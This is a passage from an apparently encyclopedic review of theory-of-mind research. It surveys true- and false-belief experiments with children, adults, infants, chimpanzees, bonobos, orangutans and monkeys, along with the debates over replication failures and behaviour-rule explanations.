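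Fabricius and colleagues also reanalysed 76 groups of results from 19 publications, covering 1,324 children. On average, three-year-olds passed true-belief tests 87% of the time, four-year-olds 76%, five-year-olds 53%, and older children 71%. Performance fell with age only in some versions of the test, including those where the agent left and returned and those where the experimenter asked where the agent would look "first". Almost all children passed when the experimenter reminded them that the agent had seen the object.

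### Is the question too easy?

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) suggest instead that older children fail because the question is odd. When nobody is mistaken, the answer is so obvious that an older child may suspect a trick and look for a less obvious answer. Three-year-olds do not think about why an adult is asking, so they give the obvious answer. On this account, older children fail because they understand more about conversation rather than less about belief.

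Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy tested this by changing the task. The table gives the pass rates they found for standard true-belief tests, as Fabricius and colleagues report them.

| Question | 3 years | 3½ | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Where will she look first?" | 67% | 64% | 21% | 22% | 15% | 40% | 83% |
| "Where does she think it is?" | 76% | – | 70% | – | 80% | – | – |

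Six-year-olds did far better with the second question. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy also found that children who passed the false-belief test no longer tended to fail the true-belief test. In this version the agent left and returned, which should have made it harder according to Fabricius and colleagues. However, the experiment included no five-year-olds, who had the lowest pass rate in the reanalysis.

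Both sides agree that "first" suggests the first search will fail. Fabricius and colleagues think it triggers the two rules in children who do not understand belief, while Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy think it misleads children who do. The eight-year-olds are more of a problem for Fabricius and colleagues, who think children start to reason about beliefs after six. Only four of the eight-year-olds passed, though just ten were tested. Of the 21 groups behind the fall and recovery in the reanalysis of "first" questions (leaving out those with a reminder), 16 come from Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's experiments, so the pattern is not independent support for the two rules.

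Fabricius and colleagues make two replies. First, reminding children that Maxi saw the chocolate should make the question even more obvious, yet children then do better. Second, when the 23 children who passed only the false-belief test explained their wrong true-belief answers, only three tried to explain away the true belief, for instance by saying that Sarah had forgotten. Neither reply is decisive. A reminder also makes clear which fact the question is about, which could remove any suspicion of a trick. And a child may suspect a trick without being able to say so.

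Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) found that children did worse on a true-belief test if they had just taken a false-belief test, as one would expect if the first story taught them to look for a twist. Fabricius and colleagues found no significant effect of order in their 45 children. But 53% of those who took the true-belief test first passed it, which implies that only about 35% of the others did. The difference is in the same direction as in the first study, and the groups were too small to rule out a real effect.

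The oddness of the question could explain why children fail true-belief tests, but it does not explain the results with three options or with ignorant agents, where the question makes sense to ask. Those results still give good reason to doubt that a five-year-old who passes the two-option test is attributing a belief. Failing a true-belief test is much weaker evidence that a child cannot attribute beliefs.

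### Adults

Adults pass tests like these easily, so researchers measure how long they take to answer, as in the comparison of "knows" and "thinks" in the previous section. Back and Apperly (2010) timed adults' answers about agents with true and false beliefs. Response times for both kinds of belief varied with the demands of the task, and Back and Apperly concluded that adults do not attribute true beliefs automatically. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that adults simply attribute true beliefs by default, though some differences between true and false beliefs remained.

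Adults also make mistakes when they infer what someone knows. In *Naïve epistemics* (2026), Bio and Khemlani gave them puzzles about a scavenger hunt. In one, Taylor is in the study and knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear". The library is locked, and there is a globe in it. It follows that the password is "pear", but nothing indicates that Taylor knows this. Bio and Khemlani call the conclusion that Taylor knows the password an *omniscience error*. In epistemic logic, the closure principle would justify this conclusion only if Taylor also knew about the globe.

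Participants built their answers by clicking on words and phrases, so they did not have to judge a ready-made wrong answer. In the first experiment, 54 participants each solved 16 such problems and made omniscience errors on 44% of them. The rate was 33% when the agent had no access to the relevant room and 54% when the agent was in it. The 33% is the fairer measure, because an agent in a room with a globe has probably seen it, yet Bio and Khemlani counted answers that credited the agent with this knowledge as errors.

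Participants might have been copying "knows" or "believes" from the puzzle, so in a second experiment Bio and Khemlani used "understands" and "thinks" in the puzzles but kept "knows" and "believes" among the answers. The error rate was 50%, and 39 of the 43 participants made at least one error. Participants still made omniscience errors in later versions that explicitly said the agent did not know about the object.

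Bio and Khemlani's theory attributes these errors to how people keep track of who knows or believes what. People build a *mental model*, a simplified representation of a possible situation, and tag it with the agent who knows or believes it. Taylor's knowledge is represented by a model containing a globe and the password "pear", tagged "Taylor knows". The real globe belongs in a separate model, but keeping two models takes working memory. Many people instead add the fact about the real globe to Taylor's model, so the tag also covers the conclusion they draw.

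The theory also holds that people combine models that carry the same agent's tag, and that combining knowledge with belief gives only belief. For example, if Ruhi knows that she will attend one of two universities and believes that it will not be the second, it follows only that she *believes* she will attend the first. According to the theory, people also treat knowledge as ruling out alternatives, whereas belief leaves open the possibility that the agent is wrong. Belief should therefore be harder to reason about, because there are more possibilities to consider. In the first experiment, the error rate was slightly higher for "believes" (47%) than for "knows" (41%).

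Fabricius and colleagues describe five-year-olds who deny that Sarah knows something she has seen. Bio and Khemlani's adults make the opposite mistake, crediting Taylor with a fact that Taylor has had no chance to learn. Adults can clearly attribute ignorance, so their mistakes on these puzzles show that they do not always use this ability.

### What the words leave open

When people explain an agent's action, an explanation that seems to attribute a false belief needs a control condition as much as a prediction does. Fabricius and colleagues showed 46 children and 14 adults an agent walking towards an empty cupboard and asked why. In one story, the agent had seen chocolate put in the cupboard and was mistaken about where it was now. In the other, the agent had never seen where the toy went. Of the children, 39% said at least once that the mistaken agent "thinks" the object is there, and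 33% said the same of the ignorant agent. Among adults, the figures were 50% and 36%. "Thinks" can mean "believes" or "guesses", and some children may use it to mean "gets it wrong".

The questions can be ambiguous, as well as the answers. Bloom and German point out that a child may take "Where will Sally look?" to mean "Where should she look?" The right answer would then be the object's real location, so a child who understands Sally's belief can still fail. Adding "first" makes this reading less likely, but also hints that her first search will fail. Adding the word raises scores on false-belief tests and lowers them on true-belief tests, so both scores may partly reflect the wording of the question.

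Spoken tests are most informative in combination. Suppose a child predicts that a mistaken Sally will look in the empty box where she left the object rather than in another empty box, that a Sally who watched the move will look in the real place, and that an ignorant Sally will guess. The behaviour rule that agents return to where they last saw an object would produce all three answers, but neither the facts alone nor the two rules of perceptual access reasoning would. The behaviour rule would not give the answer in the Smarties test, because the newcomer has never seen what is inside the box. A child who also passes that test would need a separate rule about labels, whereas attributing beliefs covers both cases.

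## Experiments with infants' and toddlers' looking and helping

A spoken question can trip up a child who understands Sally's belief, so psychologists have also studied what children do without being questioned. This lets them test infants too young to talk. Since 2005, experiments of this kind have suggested that infants attribute false beliefs in their second year, long before most children pass the spoken tests. However, many of these results have failed to replicate.

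### Three measures

In a *violation-of-expectation* test, infants watch an agent act, and the experimenter times how long they look, on the assumption that they look longer at unexpected events. In an *anticipatory-looking* test, an eye tracker records where they look just before the agent acts. In a helping test, they can fetch something for the agent or warn it, and their choice suggests what they think the agent wants or is about to do.

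Suppose Sally left her marble in the basket, and while she was out, someone moved it to the box or took it away. The table shows how infants should react, depending on which state of mind they attribute to her.

| Measure | False belief | Ignorance, so she might go anywhere | Ignorance, so she will get it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking longer (marble now in the box) | if she reaches into the box | equally long for either reach | if she reaches into the box |
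| Looking ahead (marble gone) | towards the basket | no preference | no preference |
| Warning (marble gone, something nasty in both) | about the basket | about both equally | about both equally |

As in the spoken tests, when only one container is wrong, a child who merely expects ignorant agents to make mistakes will respond like a child who attributes a false belief. If the marble is taken away, both containers are wrong, so expecting a mistake no longer predicts which one the agent will search.

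### Looking longer and looking ahead

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) carried out the first well-known study, with 15-month-olds. Baillargeon, Scott and He describe its design in *False-belief understanding in infants*. A woman hid a toy in a green box and then twice reached into that box. In one condition, the toy moved to a yellow box while she was away. When she came back, infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than into the green one. In another condition, the toy moved to the yellow box while she watched, then returned to the green box after she left. Infants then looked longer if she reached into the green box, so they were not just reacting to a change in which box she used.

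Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants merely associate the woman, the toy and the place where they last saw them together, and look longer at any new combination. That would explain the results in both conditions. Baillargeon and colleagues reply that infants do not always look longer at new combinations. When an agent has repeatedly grasped one object and then grasps a second, infants look longer only if she could also see the second object earlier.

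Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action anticipation through attribution of false belief by 2 year olds*, measured anticipatory looking in 25-month-olds. On a screen, an agent sat behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet put a ball in one of the boxes, the windows lit up with a chime, and the agent reached through the window above the ball. After two practice trials like this, the puppet took the ball away while the agent's back was turned. When she turned back, the windows lit up and an eye tracker recorded which window the child looked at first.

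The test had two versions. In one, the agent saw the puppet move the ball from the left box to the right one before she turned away, so she should have reached right. In the other, she saw the ball go into the left box but missed both its move to the right and its removal, so she should have reached left. Children who looked at the last place the ball had been would be right only in the first version, and children who looked at the first place would be right only in the second.

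Southgate and colleagues tested 36 children but analysed only 20, ten in each version. Most of these 20 looked at the correct window. The researchers left out children who had not looked ahead correctly in the second practice trial, when the agent was not mistaken about anything.

### Ignorance or false belief?

Neither study included an ignorant agent for comparison. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) added one in a looking-time experiment with 18-month-olds. They used two toy penguins that looked identical when whole, though one came apart into two pieces. In the practice trials, a woman always found the two-piece penguin in pieces, put a key inside it and assembled it. Later, while she was away, an experimenter assembled the two-piece penguin and put it under a transparent cover, and put the other penguin under an opaque one. When the woman returned with the key, she should have mistaken the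 visible penguin for the one-piece toy and reached for the opaque cover. Infants looked longer when she reached for the transparent cover.

In the ignorance version, both covers were opaque, so she couldn't know which penguin was where. Infants looked about equally long whichever cover she chose. If they had expected ignorance to lead to error, they would have looked longer when she chose correctly.

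The early helping studies also failed to separate false belief from ignorance. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) had a man hide a toy in one of two boxes and leave. An experimenter then moved the toy to the other box and locked both. When the man came back and struggled to open the empty box, most 18-month-olds helped him by going to the box that held the toy. If he had watched the move, they helped him open the empty box. But infants who thought only that the man didn't know where his toy was would also lead him to it.

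Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012), in *18-Month-Olds Predict Specific Action Mistakes Through Attribution of False Belief, Not Ignorance*, solved this problem by having infants warn an adult before she made a mistake. A woman played with a toy at two containers and acted disgusted when she touched crumpled tissues. She left the toy in one container and went out. A second experimenter moved the toy to the other container, later put it in her pocket, and left disgusting material in both containers. The woman came back, said she wanted to keep playing, and walked slowly towards the table while the experimenters recorded where the infant pointed.

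The second experiment repeated the first, except that the woman acted the same way at both containers before leaving. In the third, she took the toy back out and handed it to the second experimenter, so she did not know which container it would be in. Each experiment had 19 infants. In the table, the *first container* is the one where she had put the toy.

| Woman's state | Points per trial, first container | Points per trial, other container | Infants pointing more to the first | Infants pointing more to the other |
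| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | 0.71 | 0.41 | 12 | 1 |
| False belief, actions matched | 0.38 | 0.18 | 9 | 2 |
| Ignorance | 0.44 | 0.46 | 4 | 6 |

Of the infants who favoured one container, 21 of 24 chose the first container when the woman was mistaken, and 4 of 10 did when she was ignorant. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but the samples were small and the infants' first points did not reliably favour either container. Infants who expected an ignorant person to get it wrong would not produce this pattern.

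A behaviour rule such as "people go back to where they left their toy" can still explain these results, because it predicts the first container in the first two experiments and neither container in the third. Knudsen and Liszkowski accept that a general enough rule makes the same predictions as attributing a belief, but object that sceptics often devise their rules after seeing the results.

*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Atsushi Senju and colleagues that tested whether infants predict actions from visible cues alone. Some 18-month-olds first tried on an opaque blindfold, and others tried on one that looked identical but was see-through. They then watched an actor put on the same kind of blindfold while a puppet removed an object. Only infants who had worn the opaque one expected her to act on a false belief. The actor looked the same to both groups,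 so visible cues alone would not explain the difference. The infants must have used their own experience of the blindfold to work out what she could see.

Another looking-time experiment suggests that infants may not tie a belief to a particular person. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, one woman saw where the toy went and a different woman reached for it, and infants treated the second woman as if she shared the first one's belief. An observer who properly attributed beliefs would not assume this without reason to think the first woman had told the second.

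### Two subsystems or a minimal theory of mind

Baillargeon and colleagues explain the positive results with two subsystems, both of which work without conscious awareness.

The first is active within the first months of life and deals with what an agent wants, knows and has missed. If Sally cannot see something that the infant sees, a *masking mechanism* blocks that fact, and the infant predicts her actions from the remaining facts. This is close to the factive tracking described earlier. Masking removes the marble's new location from what the infant takes Sally to know, but does not replace it with a false location.

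The second subsystem, which is working by the second year, handles cases where an agent is mistaken. A *decoupling mechanism* keeps a separate picture of the scene that includes Sally's error, so the infant can predict that she will go to the basket.

If infants can attribute false beliefs, three-year-olds' failure on the spoken test needs explaining. Baillargeon and colleagues argue that a spoken question also requires children to select an answer and hold back what they themselves know, and that doing everything at once overloads them. Holding back cannot be the whole difficulty, because young children still perform at chance when Anne takes the marble away completely, which leaves them no true location to hold back. Baillargeon and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of selecting an answer, and predict that practice in doing so might help.

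Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill doubt that infants represent beliefs at all. Representing beliefs seems to depend on language and on *executive function*, the ability to control attention and suppress responses, and infants have little of either. Butterfill and Apperly compare tracking beliefs with avoiding poisonous food. Someone who doesn't know what a toxin is can still avoid many toxins by rejecting food that smells bad, and they ask whether belief has "something like an odour" that infants could use in the same way.

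Their candidate is *registration*, a relation between an agent, an object and the place where the agent last encountered it. An infant who represents that Sally registers the marble in the basket, and that agents act on what they register, will expect her to go there. This infant is doing more than following a behaviour rule, because registration is a state of Sally's that guides her actions. But registration is simpler than belief because it relates Sally directly to the object, however she thinks of it. Infants who track only registrations should therefore fail to predict what an agent will do when she mistakes one object for another. The penguin experiment appears to involve this kind of mistake, so if its result is reliable, it favours Baillargeon and colleagues.

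Apperly and Butterfill argue that adults keep the simpler system alongside full belief attribution. As evidence, adults in one study took longer to locate a ball when an onlooker was wrong about where it was, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to their task.

### The replication failures

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the anticipatory-looking study with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Southgate and Csibra took part, and the team used the original videos, except that a bell replaced the sound of a telephone. The analysis excluded 70 children because of procedural errors, inattention or a failure to look at either side in the test. Of the other 90, 49 looked ahead correctly in the second practice trial (54%, compared with 65% in the original study). Of those 49, 22 (45%) then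 looked to the correct side when the agent was mistaken.

Even in the practice trial, the children performed at about chance level. Kampis and colleagues therefore concluded that the videos do not reliably prompt children to predict actions, and so can't show whether two-year-olds attribute false beliefs. This result removes a piece of evidence for early belief attribution but is not evidence against it.

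Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, report that conceptual replications of looking-time studies have mostly failed and replications of helping studies have had mixed results. However, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, found that after someone told a mistaken agent "The ball is in the cup!", infants looked longer if she reached for the box than for the cup. This fits belief attribution, but infants would react the same way if they thought only that the agent had been ignorant and now knew.

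Several replications found that children looked to the right place when the agent had a true belief but looked at random when its belief was false. Children would be expected to do this if they can tell knowledge from ignorance but do not represent false beliefs.

### ManyBabies 2

Researchers who had run successful studies then collaborated with researchers whose studies had failed in ManyBabies 2, a multi-laboratory project. They first tested whether anticipatory looking could distinguish knowledge from ignorance, leaving false belief for later. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, tested in 47 laboratories. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full report.

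In the animation, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In four practice trials, the bear watched the mouse come out and hide in a box, then followed it through the tunnel. Toddlers and adults both tended to look at the correct exit before the bear emerged. The exclusion rate for toddlers was also lower with the new animation, at 36% compared with 69% in the replication by Kampis and colleagues.

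In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear left briefly but came back in time to watch the move. In the ignorance condition, the bear saw the mouse enter the tunnel, then left and did not see it hide in either box. In both conditions, the bear then entered the tunnel and the picture froze for four seconds. Each participant saw both conditions, but the main analysis used only the first. The table shows how much participants looked at the exit nearest the mouse, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical models.

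| Group | Measure | Bear knows | Bear is ignorant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | Share of looking time | 58% | 38% |
| Adults | First look | 62% | 40% |
| Toddlers | Share of looking time | 56% | 66% |
| Toddlers | First look | 57% | 69% |

The adults clearly distinguished the two states. The toddlers looked towards the mouse in both conditions, but more when the bear was ignorant, which was the opposite of the prediction. For looking time, the data were 21 times as likely under a model with a difference between the conditions as under one without, so that difference was probably not just noise. For first looks, they were only 2.4 times as likely.

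This result matters for claims about false belief because an observer who attributes a false belief to the bear must at least take into account that the bear missed something. The planned false-belief version uses nearly the same events, except that the bear sees the first hiding place and misses only the move. If toddlers do not respond appropriately when the bear has missed both hiding places, passing the harder false-belief version would be weak evidence that they attribute beliefs, and failing it might only reflect the difficulty they already have with the simpler version.

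Schuwerk and colleagues do not conclude that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance. They had designed the conditions to match the later false-belief test, which made the task more complicated than necessary. Toddlers looked back and forth between the mouse and the bear only about 1.3 times during the mouse's move, compared with 2.5 times for adults, so they may not have noticed what the bear saw. They may also have been getting bored, since their correct looking had declined over the practice trials, and the knowledge condition was the fifth time they had seen the bear chase a mouse it had watched hide. Or they may have understood that the bear was ignorant and expected the mouse to help by revealing its hiding place. None of these explanations has been tested. The pattern did not depend on the toddlers' age or on how well they had done in practice.

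Butterfill and Apperly cite independent evidence of some competence, from studies in which children in their second year point things out to others in ways that depend on what the other person knows. The toddlers' problem may therefore lie in this particular task, but the ManyBabies 2 results cannot show whether it does.

The adults looked mostly at the wrong exit when the bear was ignorant, as if they expected ignorance to lead to error. That expectation alone could let them pass a false-belief test with two exits, so comparing false belief with knowledge would not be enough to show that they attributed a false belief.

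### Belief against perceptual access

Garnham and Perner (2001) had children aged two and a half to four help a character who was about to come down one of two slides, each leading to a box. The children moved a mat to the slide they expected the character to use. More children placed the mat correctly in both the true-belief and false-belief trials than placed it incorrectly in both. But 24 of the 47 children moved it to the slide leading to the object in both trials.

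Barone and colleagues tested this idea again with 81 three- and four-year-olds, who used a sieve to catch a hungry bear. They added a condition in which the bear had not seen where the food was first put or that it was later moved. Children who track only perceptual access should treat this ignorant bear like a mistaken one, whereas children who attribute beliefs should expect the mistaken bear to go to the empty box and should hesitate more when the bear is ignorant.

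When the bear had a true belief, 77% of the children looked first towards the food, compared with 43% when it was mistaken and 51% when it was ignorant. The last two figures did not differ reliably from chance or from each other. The children also mostly did not distinguish a mistaken bear from an ignorant one on the other measures, including signs of hesitation. The study replicated the difference between true and false belief, but children could show this difference just by tracking what the bear had seen.

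The looking and catching measures were related to one another but, except for the first look in the false-belief condition, largely unrelated to success on a standard spoken test, so they may measure a different ability. The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Knudsen and Liszkowski, whose 18-month-olds distinguished a mistaken adult from an ignorant one. Children about twice that age in this study did not, possibly because the bear's food was still in one of the boxes, where it could attract their attention, whereas the woman's toy was gone.

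## Experiments with apes and monkeys

Apes and monkeys can't answer spoken questions, so researchers infer what they expect from what they take, where they look and how they help. Early results were mostly negative. In Daniel Povinelli's experiments in the 1990s, chimpanzees begged from a person with a bucket over his head as readily as from one who could see them. They also ignored which of two people had seen where the food went, or took this into account only after scores of rewarded trials.

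Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suspected that these tasks were unnatural because they required a chimpanzee to rely on a helpful human for food. Chimpanzees usually compete for any food that one animal can keep for itself, so the researchers built their experiments around competition.

### Competitive feeding

In *competitive feeding*, a subordinate chimpanzee (the observer) and a dominant one (the agent) go after the same food, and the dominant takes whatever it can see. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues put one piece of food in the open and another behind a barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. The subordinate had a small head start, so it had to choose before the dominant came in. Subordinates went for the hidden food much more often than for the visible food.

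A year later, Hare, Call and Tomasello tested whether subordinates also consider what a rival saw earlier. Each trial had four steps.

1. The two chimpanzees wait in cages on either side of a middle cage, which contains two cloth barriers.
2. An experimenter puts a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one barrier. She watches under her partly raised door, and can also see whether the dominant's door is open.
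3. The experimenter closes the dominant's door and opens the subordinate's.
4. The dominant's door opens once the subordinate touches the floor of the middle cage, or after 30 seconds if she stays where she is.

When the subordinate chooses, she always sees two barriers, a piece of fruit and a closed door. The conditions differ only in what the dominant saw beforehand.

| Rival | What the rival saw | Where the rival should go |
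| --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | the fruit going to its final place | to the fruit |
| Uninformed | nothing | to either barrier |
| Misinformed | the fruit going behind one barrier, but not its later move to the other | to the wrong barrier |

Eight of the nine subordinates got more food when the rival was uninformed than in a matched condition with an informed rival, and the ninth did equally well in both. The counts were the same when misinformed rivals were compared with informed ones. When the rival was informed, some subordinates stared at its closed door for the whole 30 seconds. The subordinates did not improve over the four sessions, so they probably did not learn the right response during the experiment.

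Subordinates went for the food even when a misinformed dominant had watched the experimenter hide it, so seeing a dominant watch the hiding was not enough to make them afraid to take it. In a second experiment, the experimenters sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not. Seven of eight subordinates got more food when facing the replacement and none got less, so subordinates were keeping track of which rival had seen the food.

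The subordinates treated informed rivals differently from the others, but they treated misinformed and uninformed rivals alike. An observer that attributed false beliefs would have reason to be bolder with a misinformed rival, which should go to the wrong barrier, than with an uninformed one, which might guess right. These results therefore don't show that the subordinates distinguished false belief from ignorance. Hare and colleagues suggested that chimpanzees may "rewind" the scene, recalling what the rival could see during the hiding and acting as if it were looking now.

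A third experiment used two pieces of fruit, only one of which the dominant had seen in its current place. Subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attributed this partly to a new tactic among the dominants, which followed the subordinate in 34% of trials. A subordinate gains little by choosing the fruit its rival hasn't seen if the rival will follow it anyway.

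### A failure to find the effect

In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) repeated the experiments from 2000 with seven chimpanzees and added further controls. Again, subordinates tended to end up with the hidden piece. However, this would happen even if subordinates did not know what the dominant could see, because the dominant usually takes the piece in the open and leaves the other. Only the subordinate's first move, before the dominant enters, can show that she considered what the dominant could see. Across five experiments, the subordinates did not reliably reach for the hidden piece first.

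The two teams measured the subordinate's first move differently. Hare and colleagues judged on the spot which piece of food she was heading for. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli recorded which piece she reached for and checked their scores against video, because their chimpanzees often walked straight over one piece without taking it.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli tested another explanation for a preference for hidden food. Dominants tend to take over food in the open, so subordinates may get into the habit of feeding beside walls and other structures. In one experiment, the researchers turned the barrier sideways so that it hid nothing. Five of the six subordinates reached first for the food beside it more often than for the food in the open, compared with four of six when the barrier did block the rival's view. But this effect was weak and did not replicate, so neither explanation was well supported.

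Their testing area was smaller than the original one and the pieces of food were closer together, partly because they had worked from a preprint that gave the wrong distance. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello later found the preference for hidden food in a new group of chimpanzees, and reported that it depended critically on the space in which the animals competed (*Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*). The effect therefore seems real but fragile. It may also not extend to all primates, since Krachun (2009) notes that the same method gave no evidence that capuchin monkeys recognise what a dominant animal can see.

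The experiments with informed and uninformed rivals are less open to these doubts. They used one piece of food, always behind a barrier, so a habit of feeding beside structures would not make subordinates treat the two kinds of rival differently.

### Behaviour rules and how to test them

Even a reliable effect would not show how the subordinate chooses. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) that chimpanzees learn regularities in behaviour, and that also crediting them with a theory of mind explains nothing more. In 2007, Derek Penn and Povinelli applied this objection to competitive feeding, arguing that a subordinate needs only to avoid food that a dominant has oriented towards if that dominant is still present. This requires her to remember who was facing the food, but not to think that the rival knows anything.

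The objection is hard to answer because an observer can only work out what a rival knows from visible cues, such as an open door or the direction of the rival's head. The observer could also use any of these cues to predict what the rival will do without attributing knowledge to it. More comparisons between a rival that was looking and one that was not therefore can't show whether the observer attributed knowledge.

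Penn and Povinelli proposed a protocol designed so that narrow rules would fail. A chimpanzee first learns how a rival behaves in a few simple cases. The experimenters then give it varied transfer tests, in which food moves, disappears or changes places with other food, sometimes in the rival's view and sometimes not. A chimpanzee that has learned only the cues from training should get some of these wrong, while one with a general grasp of what rivals know should get them right without further training. Researchers later built computer versions of competitive feeding to test neural networks in a similar way.

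Defenders of theory of mind in apes reply that the list of behaviour rules keeps growing. Call and Tomasello (2008) point out that such a rule works only in situations very like those where the animal learned it, whereas an animal that understands what others are trying to do can also predict their behaviour in new situations. *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, 2008) describes an experiment designed to rule out the explanation that chimpanzees follow a rule of avoiding food that a rival has looked at.

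Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three opaque buckets, two of which held food. One, the observer, had seen both pieces go in, and the other, the rival, had seen only one. When the rival chose first, out of the observer's sight, it had probably taken the piece it knew about, so the observer's best choice was the other piece. When the observer chose first, either piece would do. The rule implies that in both cases the observer should avoid the piece the rival saw.

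Ten chimpanzees took part. Excluding choices of the empty bucket, they picked the piece the rival had not seen 59% of the time when they chose second and 50% when they chose first. The difference was statistically significant but small. It came mostly from a drop in choices of the piece the rival knew about, from 58 of 120 trials when they chose first to 43 when they chose second. The chimpanzees also picked the empty bucket more often when they chose second.

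To account for all these results, a rule about avoiding food has to become steadily more elaborate.

| Result | What the rule needs |
| --- | --- |
| Subordinates take food that the dominant has not seen | avoid food that a dominant has looked at |
| They take food that moved after the dominant looked | ... in the place where it is now |
| They take food when a new dominant has replaced the one that looked | ... if that dominant is still there |
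| They avoid the food only after the rival's turn | ... and has had a chance to take it |

Kaminski and colleagues accept that someone could devise a rule to explain every result, but think the variety of results makes this very unlikely. Their argument would be stronger if each result needed its own rule, but the familiar rule that agents return to where they last saw an object explains all four. A rival following this rule will take only food that is still where the rival last saw it.

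A better test keeps every visible cue the same and varies only the observer's own experience, as Senju and colleagues did with infants and blindfolds. Karg (2015) describes a similar experiment in which infants followed a blindfolded adult's gaze less after wearing an opaque blindfold themselves than after wearing a see-through one. A behaviour rule learned from watching others would not predict that difference.

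### Failures on tests of belief

Kaminski and colleagues also tested for false belief, using the three-container design that Nagel describes. A rival saw a piece of banana go into one bucket. The experimenter then either moved the banana or lifted it and put it back. The rival chose first, unseen, and the observer could then choose a bucket or settle for a piece of apple under a separate cup.

If the rival did not see the last step, an observer that attributes beliefs should expect the rival to find the banana after a lift but miss it after a move. The observer should therefore go for the banana more often after a move. Six-year-old children did this. Eight chimpanzees went for the banana more often when the rival had not seen the last step, but did so equally often whether or not the banana had moved. They treated rivals with false beliefs and rivals with accidentally true beliefs alike.

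This failure is also a problem for the sceptics' best rule, that a chimpanzee expects rivals to return to where they last saw the food. A chimpanzee using that rule would have passed, because the food is still there after a lift. The results better fit a cruder rule, that a chimpanzee expects a rival to take the food if the rival saw the last thing that happened to the food.

However, the task may be difficult for other reasons. Three-year-old children did not take into account what the rival had seen, although many children of that age can tell knowledge from ignorance when asked. Kaminski and colleagues suggested that chimpanzees might understand false belief but find it even harder than young children do to ignore where the food really is.

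Rhesus monkeys show a similar pattern in looking-time tests. Drew Marticorena and colleagues (2011) had monkeys watch a person who had seen which of two boxes contained a piece of fruit. The monkeys looked longer when the person reached into the wrong box. When the fruit had moved without the person seeing it, the monkeys looked equally long whichever box the person chose.

Daniel Horschler, Laurie Santos and Evan MacLean (2019) tested accidentally true belief in the same species. While the person could not see, either the fruit came out of its box and went straight back in, or the box only opened and closed. When the box had only opened and closed, the monkeys still looked longer if the person reached into the wrong box. When the fruit had come out and gone back, they no longer did, although it was where the person had last seen it. The movement of the fruit itself, rather than mere distraction,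 seems to have ended their expectation that the person would find it.

### Apes that pass

Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported the first clear success in 2016, using the anticipatory-looking test that Southgate and colleagues had designed for toddlers. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes how they made the test interesting for apes. In one video, a person dressed as a gorilla hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. In some versions, the gorilla moves to the other haystack while the man watches, and he then leaves. In others, it moves after he has left. The gorilla then runs away before the man comes back to look for it.

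Krupenye and colleagues tested about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, and 29 of them looked at one of the two hiding places at the critical moment. Most of those looked first where the man should have believed the gorilla was. Because the gorilla had gone, expecting the man to make an error out of ignorance would not have helped the apes, but they could have passed by expecting him to go where he last saw it. The researchers acknowledged this, and added that the same rule could explain success on any such test with a change of location.

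Sceptics who rely on that rule have to explain why apes apply it to haystacks and not to buckets of food, and people who think that apes attribute beliefs have to explain the same difference. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, suggest that food is part of the explanation. In most earlier tests, apes had to work out what someone believed to win food for themselves, and the prospect of food may have distracted them.

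In one experiment, 34 apes took the helping test used with infants and got a grape whatever they did. An assistant moved a man's object from one box to another, and the man then tugged at the first box, which was now empty. Both boxes were locked. A helpful ape should unlock the box holding the object if the man had not seen the move, and the empty box if he had.

Because the infant version could not distinguish false belief from ignorance, Buttelmann and colleagues ran a second study with 29 of the apes and added an ignorance control. In the control, the man left while the assistant was still holding the object, so he had no particular belief about where it was when he came back and pulled at the empty box.

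| Study | Man's state | Trials in which apes chose the box with the object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | False belief | 76.5% |
| 1 | True belief | 53.1% |
| 2 | False belief | 72.0% |
| 2 | Ignorance | 50.1% |

The apes did not simply fetch the object for anyone who did not know where it was, so this experiment is one of the few with apes or monkeys that separate false belief from ignorance. In the true-belief condition, the apes should have preferred the empty box but chose at random. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that the apes found it hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box. A rule can still explain the overall pattern, namely that if someone pulls at the place where he last saw his object, he wants the object. This rule would apply only in the false-belief conditions.

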